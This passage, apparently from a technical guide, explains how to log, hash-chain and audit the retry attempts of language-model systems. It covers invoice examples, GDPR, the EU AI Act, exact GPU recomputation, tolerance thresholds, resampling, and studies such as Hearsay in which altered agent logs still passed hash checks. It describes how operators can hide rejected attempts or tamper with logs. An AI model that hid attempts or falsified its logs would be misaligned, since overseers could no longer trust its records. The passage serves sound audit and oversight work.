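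The score supports this. 59.09% matches 13 out of 22 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 30. The researchers skip a run when the retries produce no valid output, so eight tasks may have dropped out of the calculation. If those eight counted as failures, the score would be 43%, still the highest in the category but much closer to DeepSeek-v3.2's 37%.

Retries do not explain the scores in general. DeepSeek-v3.2 needed them on only 1.7% of calls, while Ministral-3B needed them on 26.7% and scored 6.7%. The paper is also inconsistent about which outputs were discarded. The main text defines invalid outputs by structure alone, and reports that impossible values worsened some results for models without instruction training. That could not have happened if the software had replaced every such value. The retry rates that Abaskohi and colleagues published make the problem visible, but measuring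 the bias would require the discarded outputs and the reason for each rejection.

### What to write down for each attempt

An attempt log should have one entry for the retry policy and one for every attempt, including attempts that end before the model finishes its reply. The table lists the fields.

| Field | Content | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Retry policy | The cap, what counts as an attempt, the rule for accepting an output, and the time someone fixed them | Shows that nobody changed the rules after seeing the outputs |
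| Attempt number and start time | Written before the call | Reveals an attempt that crashed |
| Type of attempt | First draw, new sample, repair, same request sent again, or another model | These types have different error rates |
| Boundary condition | Weights, code, settings, prompt, context, seed and tool results, or references to stored copies | Allows recomputation and explains why two outputs differ |
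| Output | The complete reply before any processing, even if it is broken | Allows someone to run a corrected check on it |
| Check | Name, version, the environment it ran in, and every verdict | The same output can pass one version and fail another |
| Reason for the next step | The specific failure and the response that the policy prescribes | Shows why the system tried again |
| Final decision | Accepted output or handover, and the person or rule responsible | Connects the log to what happened afterwards |

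The software should record the policy and the start of each attempt before it calls the model. Khurdi's software recorded a description of each batch only after it finished. After a pause and a crash, three data files had no description, and nobody can now recover the exact versions of the code and test environment that produced them. The study's main miss rate of 80% comes from these files.

A log should also separate the settings a program requested from those that took effect. In Khurdi's study, the run logs list a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, but the program never read that setting and the actual limit was 4,096. Usami and colleagues describe their settings as requests and list what they could not establish about the hosted models, including the server's version, the number format and any fingerprint of the weights. They did not fill these gaps with details of the current service.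 Recording "unknown" is more useful than recording a guess, because readers then know that they may be unable to repeat the call.

For example, a company has this policy for the smudged invoice, INV-2071. The model gets up to three draws, each with a new random seed. If a connection fails, the program sends the same request again with the same seed, at most twice, and this does not use up a draw. The system accepts the first output that passes the sum check, and if none passes, a clerk reads the page. The log then contains these three attempts:

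| Field | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 09:14:02 | 09:14:09 | 09:14:15 |
| Type | First draw | New sample | Same request sent again |
| Boundary condition | Configuration B-17, page and prompt as stored, seed 58213 | The same, but seed 90467 | The same as attempt 2 |
| Output | 240.00, 158.50, 74.50; total 500.00 | 240.00, 185 (incomplete) | 240.00, 185.50, 74.50; total 500.00 |
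| Check | Sum check, version 3.2 | Not run | Sum check, version 3.2 |
| Result | Rejected: items add up to 473.00 | None | Passed |
| Reason for the next step | Check failed, two draws left | Connection lost | First output to pass, so accepted |
| Draws used | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Hash of the previous entry | 19aa | 7c1e | b802 |
| Hash of this entry | 7c1e | b802 | 4fd9 |

"Configuration B-17" refers to a stored list of the weights, code and numerical settings, so the log doesn't have to repeat them. The accepted output comes from the third attempt but only the second draw. When the team estimates error rates by attempt number, it should count this output with other second draws, because a lost connection isn't evidence of how hard the page is to read.

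For a repair, the log also needs the exact error message that the model received. If several judges vote on an output, the log needs all their votes, or nobody can detect a program that kept asking until one of them approved. Teams also have to check whether the libraries they use retry automatically. A library that tries three times can turn one logged attempt into three draws, so the team should either turn off automatic retries or record each call separately.

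### Linking the entries with hashes

The last two rows of the example form a hash chain, with each hash, or fingerprint, shortened to four characters. The fingerprint of entry i is

h_i = H(entry_i, h_{i−1}),

where H is the hash function and h_{i−1} is the previous entry's fingerprint. The first attempt includes the fingerprint of the policy, 19aa.

If someone later changes 158.50 to 185.50 in attempt 1, the fingerprint of that entry will no longer match the value 7c1e stored in attempt 2. Deleting attempt 1 or reordering the attempts would also break the chain.

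The chain doesn't stop a person who controls the entire log. That person can change attempt 1 and recalculate every later fingerprint so that nothing mismatches, or cut entries off the end. To make such changes detectable, the company has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a public timestamping service. If the outsider received 4fd9 on Monday, nobody can alter any of the three attempts on Tuesday without being found out. The company can still rewrite later entries undetected until it hands over the next fingerprint.

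Even then, the chain shows only that the entries have not changed. It is not evidence that they were true when someone wrote them, or that they include every attempt. A company could call the model repeatedly without logging the calls, then log the first output that passed as attempt 1, and the chain would still verify.

Companies can make such omissions harder to hide by sending all model calls through a separate program that numbers and logs them and that nobody on the application team can bypass. For a hosted model, an auditor can compare the log with the vendor's bill. If the vendor charged for 1,400 calls in a month and the log has 1,150, someone has to explain the other 250. If the computation is repeatable, the auditor can also rerun some of the recorded calls.

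### Keeping less personal data

An attempt log keeps several versions of the same information, and some of them are wrong. This may matter little for a company's invoice, but a rejected output for a loan application or a medical note might contain a false statement about a named person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose and to keep it no longer than needed. In many cases, people can also ask an organization to erase their data.

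A hash chain makes deletion difficult, because removing one entry causes a mismatch with the next. The usual solution is to store the sensitive text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the text without breaking the chain.

A plain fingerprint may not protect the data. There are only a million amounts between 0.01 and 10,000.00, so anyone with the fingerprint of an invoice total in that range could fingerprint every possible total in a few seconds and find the match. To prevent this, the program should combine each text with a long random number before calculating its fingerprint, store that number with the text, and delete both together.

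After the deletion, the log still shows that attempt 1 ran at 09:14:02 and that version 3.2 of the check rejected it, as long as those fields are outside the deleted text. But nobody can see the figure 158.50, test a new check on the output or recompute the call. The company should decide how long it needs each part. It might keep full outputs until the complaints period ends, and keep the attempt numbers, check results and reasons for longer, because they take up little space and usually contain much less information about a person. The remaining entries may still count as personal data, depending on what else the company holds that could link them to someone.

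### Is fully recorded randomness good enough?

The record-determinism standard in *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* allows randomness if the record captures all of it. A record that is compatible with two different outcomes cannot fully explain why one of them happened. Recording the seed as another input removes this gap, because the seed and the rest of the boundary condition allow only one output.

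Storing everything needed to recompute an output, including the seed, is a good standard for a single model call, but it can leave out failed attempts. Suppose a company tries 31 seeds and the first 30 outputs fail the check. If it stores this information only for the last call, anyone can recompute the accepted output, but the 30 rejections remain hidden, just as they do when a scientific paper reports only one analysis out of 31.

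To close this loophole, the standard has to cover the whole decision, including the policy, every attempt and every check result. The company could also calculate each seed from the case number and attempt number, using a formula published in advance. An outsider would then recognize the last seed as number 31 and could recompute the first 30 attempts even if they were missing from the log. The company would also have to fix the case number and prompt in advance, because otherwise it could get a new series of seeds by renaming the invoice.

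In another way, the standard asks for more than some audits need. Stored replies and check results can explain why a reply was accepted even if nobody can regenerate the replies. If the company also stores the policy, and the check is an ordinary program, an auditor can rerun the check and confirm which reply passed first. If the check is itself a hosted model, the auditor cannot do this and has to rely on its stored verdicts.

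The paper's title is also broader than its standard. Random sampling with a recorded seed and batch-invariant routines can meet the standard, while a call at temperature 0 on an ordinary server can fail it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. A system that only reads supplier invoices would normally fall outside this group. The rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as elevators.

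Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the organization that uses the system. Six months may be too short for some disputes, so a company that expects later complaints may need to keep its logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

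None of these articles requires an identical rerun or mentions rejected attempts, but if a sudden rise in rejections helps to identify a risk, there is a good argument for logging it. Article 12 gives a detailed list of fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database. The list includes the time of each use, the database, and the input data for searches that led to a match. A company that followed only this list could discard the input data for searches without a match.

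The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has had guidance on model risk, supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. SS1/23 comes closer to requiring a rerun, because the PRA expects the documentation of a model's development to be detailed enough for an independent expert to understand how the model works and replicate its results. This expectation concerns the model in general, not each output it produces in use, and replicating a result does not have to mean matching every token. The guidance has no specific rule on keeping the attempts that a retry loop rejected.

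## Checking a record by running it again

An outside auditor receives the attempt log for invoice INV-2071. According to the log, the model returned 185.50 for the second item with seed 90467, and the output passed the sum check. To test this, the auditor can recompute the call and compare every byte, rerun it and allow for small differences, or draw new samples and check whether the recorded output is typical.

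| Test | Access needed | Cost | What a match shows | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | The whole boundary condition, and the same type of GPU or a program that imitates it | One rerun per record, plus the work of restoring the old setup | The recorded inputs lead to this output | The record is wrong or incomplete, or the setup or hardware differs |
| Recomputation within a tolerance | The model, the inputs, the stored text, and a distance and threshold fixed in advance | One fast pass with the seed, or several reruns without it | The output is close to what this setup produces, by the chosen distance | The difference is larger than the threshold allows |
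| New samples | The prompt and the same version of the model | Often 20 or more calls per record | The model could plausibly have produced this output | Little for one record, more for a large group |

### Recomputing the exact output

Batch-invariant kernels make a call repeatable but usually slow the server. Cankaya's 2026 ICML paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, instead keeps the ordinary kernels and records the batch size so an auditor can later add the numbers in the same order.

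Cankaya ran vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running models, on rented NVIDIA GPUs without any deterministic settings. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. In one test, ten runs on each of seven GPU types showed no differences within a type. The results depended on the number of other requests in the batch but never on their text.

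The one exception was a kernel that used atomic adds, whose order varies from run to run. It handled some models whose weights had been compressed to integers, and switching to another kernel made the same model repeatable. The finding supports the view that atomic adds are rarely why repeated calls differ, but it also shows that atomic adds are still in use.

According to Cankaya, an auditor repeating the arithmetic needs the batch size at every step as well as the weights, software versions, GPU type and parallel layout discussed earlier. Of these, only the batch size changes while a server runs, and storing it takes one whole number per step. Some servers read new prompts and generate text in the same step, and their logs must also record the length and status of each request.

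The phrase "without performance tradeoffs" in the title applies to the server. An auditor who reruns one request from a batch of 64 has to fill the other 63 places, so checking one record can take as much computation as running the whole batch.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on ordinary processors. For the small model Qwen3-4B, it exactly matched four GPU types on one of the two main parts of a layer, and an A100 on a complete pass through the model. It failed for some short inputs on an H100, where NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel that the program does not cover. The program has been tested only on NVIDIA GPUs and on a model that uses all its weights for every token, which most of the largest models do not. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Such programs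 could eventually let a company recompute old decisions after it has replaced its GPUs.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by calculating with whole numbers, which give the same bytes on a CPU and a GPU. The check works only if the system also used whole numbers to produce the original output, because the results differ slightly from those of the usual arithmetic.

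Imitating a GPU is slow, so Cankaya suggests checking a random sample. If a share p of the records is false, k independent checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1%, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one. For a large model and records of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates that these checks would occupy three powerful server processors for a day, or at least 30 processors once the extra work of imitating the GPU is included.

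The 3,200 records in this estimate come from 50 batches of 64, but the formula assumes the records are independent. If a fault affects 0.1% of batches and every record in them, the sample amounts to only 50 checks, and the chance of finding the fault falls to 5%. An auditor should spread the sample over as many batches as possible.

### Comparing bytes on fixed hardware

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service designed so that its outputs can be recomputed exactly. Each request fixes the GPU type, driver, software and seed, and the kernels are batch-invariant, so the record can omit the batch size. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and reply, with a signed receipt containing the hash of each.

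For a set period, anyone can demand a rerun. A committee then repeats the call inside protected hardware, which keeps the prompt private, and each member votes on whether the bytes match. If fewer than two thirds of the votes are for a match, the operator loses a deposit.

Because of the deposit, only some replies need checking. Let G be what an operator gains from a false reply, S the deposit, and π the chance of a rerun. Cheating loses money on average if πS > (1 − π)G, or equivalently π > G/(G + S). With a gain of $100 and a deposit of $9,900, checking slightly more than 1% of replies is enough, provided every rerun detects a false reply. The design also assumes that members holding at least two thirds of the committee's deposits are honest.

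Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs, for 10,000 runs in total. The hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens matched every time, and changing the batch size by up to 20% made no difference. The service was 1.8% slower than with ordinary kernels. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100. The texts may still have been the same, because a tiny change in the logits is enough to change the hash.

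The company ran these tests itself, under a narrow range of conditions. The speed test used a batch of 8, so its 1.8% slowdown is hard to compare with the larger ones others measured on busy servers. The service still relies on some closed NVIDIA code, and its receipts do not yet cover the results of outside tools.

The researchers also traced some mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on error correction. A mismatch is therefore a reason to repeat the test on another machine before accusing anyone of changing the record.

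### What a perfect match leaves open

Alves and colleagues write that "correctness can be proven by anyone through mere repetition". By correctness, they mean that the output follows from the declared model and inputs. Repeating the run would also reproduce the rejected 158.50 on INV-2071, although that figure is wrong.

A perfect match doesn't show that the log contains every rejected attempt, because an auditor can recompute an accepted sample without the earlier ones.

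A repair left out of the record is easier to detect, because the rejected output was part of the prompt. An auditor who reruns the model without that output is using a different prompt and will probably get a different result.

### Allowing for small differences

An auditor who reruns an honest record on different GPUs, or without knowing the original batch sizes, may get a different output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using the original seed and measuring how far each recorded token is from the one the auditor's model would pick. The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded reply through the model in a single pass, which is three to five times as fast as generating the text.

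In the earlier example with four words, the logits plus the seeded noise came to 2.0 for "the" and 1.4 for "all". The difference is 0 if the record contains "the" and 0.6 if it contains "all". Rounding could cause a tiny difference when two tokens are nearly tied, but a difference of 0.6 would be hard to explain that way. The auditor averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on runs known to be honest.

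More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest setups. With about 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, the average could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

The test works best for judging a provider's setup from many replies. An invoice reply is probably too short for the average to be very informative, so an auditor should also look at the largest single difference, since a changed amount could make it stand out. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that measures giving more weight to rare, large differences were better at detecting occasional sampling errors.

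Without a common seed, honest reruns can differ much more. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a system that stores a distance measure and a threshold τ with each output. An auditor reruns the step k times, measures the distance from the recorded output to each new one, and accepts the record if the median distance is at most τ.

Storing the threshold stops anyone from loosening it after an auditor objects. But the system publishes the threshold and the output together, so an outsider cannot confirm that the company chose the threshold first. Publishing the policy before the call would solve this.

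Alimoğlu tested the system on HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia. A small model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The distance between two answers was small when their lists, treated as vectors, pointed in similar directions. Alimoğlu chose a threshold of 0.608 using 15 questions and tested it on 15 others. The system accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

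The threshold did far worse when the recorded answer addressed the right question but was confidently false. The system accepted 26 of 29 such answers with one rerun and 27 of 29 with five. One of them reversed the order of two Civil War battles, but its distance from the true answer was only 0.115, because both texts were about the same battles.

More reruns cannot correct this, because they improve the estimate of the median distance without changing the true median. If the true median is below the threshold, more reruns make the system more likely to accept the record. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart, so a false answer could be much farther away and still fall below the threshold of 0.608.

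Alimoğlu also tried setting a separate threshold for each record, equal to the average distance between the new outputs plus one standard deviation. This makes the threshold strict when the new outputs are similar. With five reruns, it caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answers caught only 9.

The number of reruns matters for this rule because the auditor uses them to estimate how much honest outputs vary. With three reruns, the rule wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. With five, it rejected none, but by the formula for zero events, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 18%. Alimoğlu tested the rule on stored data from one artificial task, and no system has used it yet.

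The system would also need changes before a retry loop could use it. It identifies each result by task, step and input, and accepts only one result per combination from each operator, so a second attempt on the same page would collide with the first. Adding the attempt number to the identifier would separate them, but would not show that the log included every attempt.

### A loose threshold and a changed total

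Suppose an auditor measures the distance between two invoice replies by counting the characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the rerun's text. The rerun returns "240.00, 185.50, 74.50; total 500.00", which has 35 characters. The company set the threshold at 0.20 to allow for harmless changes in wording.

| Recorded text | Characters changed | Distance | Result |
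|---|---|---|---|
| 240.00, 185.50, 74.50; total 500.00 | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| Items 240.00, 185.50, 74.50; total 500.00 | 6 | 0.17 | Accepted |
| 240.00, 185.50, 74.50; total 900.00 | 1 | 0.03 | Accepted |

The test accepts a total that is wrong by 400.00. If every rerun returns the same text, the median distance is 0.03 whether there are five reruns or 500. A threshold of 0.02 would reject the wrong total, but also the harmless word "Items".

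The auditor needs a different distance measure that ignores the wording and requires every amount to be equal. Running the sum check again would also catch this error, but it would miss one in which an item and the total changed by the same amount.

For agents, an auditor also has to decide which parts of a run to compare. *Replayable Financial Agents* compares the final decision, the set of tools the agent used and the order in which it used them, and finds that these comparisons can give different results for the same runs. For example, two runs might approve the same payment although only one looked up the supplier's bank details.

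Any tolerance test needs the recorded text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-analysis tool whose call log stores only hashes of prompts and replies by default, to limit the data it keeps. An auditor who can regenerate a reply can compare its hash with the stored one. But changing a single character produces an unrelated hash, so the auditor cannot tell from the hashes whether two texts are nearly the same.

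### Drawing new samples

Customers of a hosted model often cannot recompute a call, but they can send the same page and prompt again. For example, an auditor could draw 20 new samples and count how often the recorded amounts appear.

A genuine output may not reappear in new draws. On the worse scan described at the beginning, the model reads the second item correctly as 185.50 in only 2% of draws. If the log genuinely records 185.50, there is still a 67% chance (0.98^20) that none of 20 new draws will produce that figure.

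Retries make such cases more common, because a check can reject the usual wrong answer and keep a rare correct one. The auditor should therefore compare an accepted output with new draws that pass the same check. Suppose again that the model writes a total of 500.00 in 99% of draws and 473.00 in the other 1%, whichever item it reads. The correct reading then makes up about 67% of the draws that pass, but only 2% of all draws. Because only about 3% of draws pass, the auditor needs many more calls.

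A new sample will almost never repeat the exact wording of a long reply. If the model gives each chosen token a probability of 0.9, the chance of drawing the same 200 tokens again is less than one in a billion. Comparing facts or decisions therefore makes more sense than comparing whole texts.

New samples show what the model usually returns, which may not be what it returned in the logged call. On the smudged page, the model returns 185.50 in 70% of draws. If it originally returned 158.50 and a clerk later corrected the log to 185.50, most new samples would match the altered entry.

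A difference may also arise because the vendor has updated the model since the recorded run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili regards rerunning a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, and *Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and replaying agents, makes the same point.

New samples are more useful for checking a large group of records. For example, a log might show that 20 smudged invoices all passed on the first attempt, although the model's output passes the check in only about 70% of draws on such pages. The chance of 20 first-attempt passes is 0.08% (0.7^20). Rejected attempts may be missing from the log, the model may have changed, or the original pages may have been easier to read.

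### Exact reruns or a complete record

Researchers disagree about whether an audit needs exact reruns. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that it doesn't if the record shows how the system arrived at a result and why it accepted it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) takes a similar approach by replaying stored model and tool responses. This approach works with hosted models and can add little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

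The case for exact reruns is that a stored reply is only a claim by whoever kept the log. Cankaya and Alves both assume that outsiders cannot simply trust the operator. Outsiders also may not have the stored replies. *Regimes* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI agents, reports that its replay is byte-identical only for someone who holds them. Without them, an outsider can recalculate the published statistics from the recorded outcomes, but cannot regenerate the outcomes.

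In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far an outsider can rely on an agent's log. They changed one program so that it left out a model reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The program's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

They also found missing entries that nobody had removed on purpose. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the program rejected the reply and prompted the model for another, but saved neither the rejected reply nor the new prompt. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, and nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing.

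Careful reading did not reliably expose altered records. One of the best model readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

Dai and colleagues got much better results by recording the messages between the agent program and the model in a second log, kept outside the program, and comparing the two logs. With rules fixed in advance, this detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers ran the tests in their own environment, and the method works only if the program cannot change the second log.

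These results weaken the case for relying on a single tamper-evident record, but they don't show that every audit needs exact reruns. A rerun tests only the entries that exist, so it would not reliably reveal missing attempts. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of systems that learn by trial and error, argues that an intact hash chain and a successful replay are separate findings, and that neither shows the record came from the claimed procedure.

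A complete record confirmed by a second, independent log seems more useful than an exact rerun for explaining why a retry loop accepted an output. An exact rerun is worth doing when someone disputes whether the declared model produced a particular reply and no independent party recorded the call.

A system can also support both. *AUDITA* (2026) traces its design to two older accountability systems for networked computers, PeerReview and CSAR. In PeerReview, each computer signed its messages in a tamper-evident log, which witnesses then audited. CSAR also logged the random choices. A retry loop could similarly send its calls through an independent log and store every seed, then rerun calls exactly only in disputed cases.
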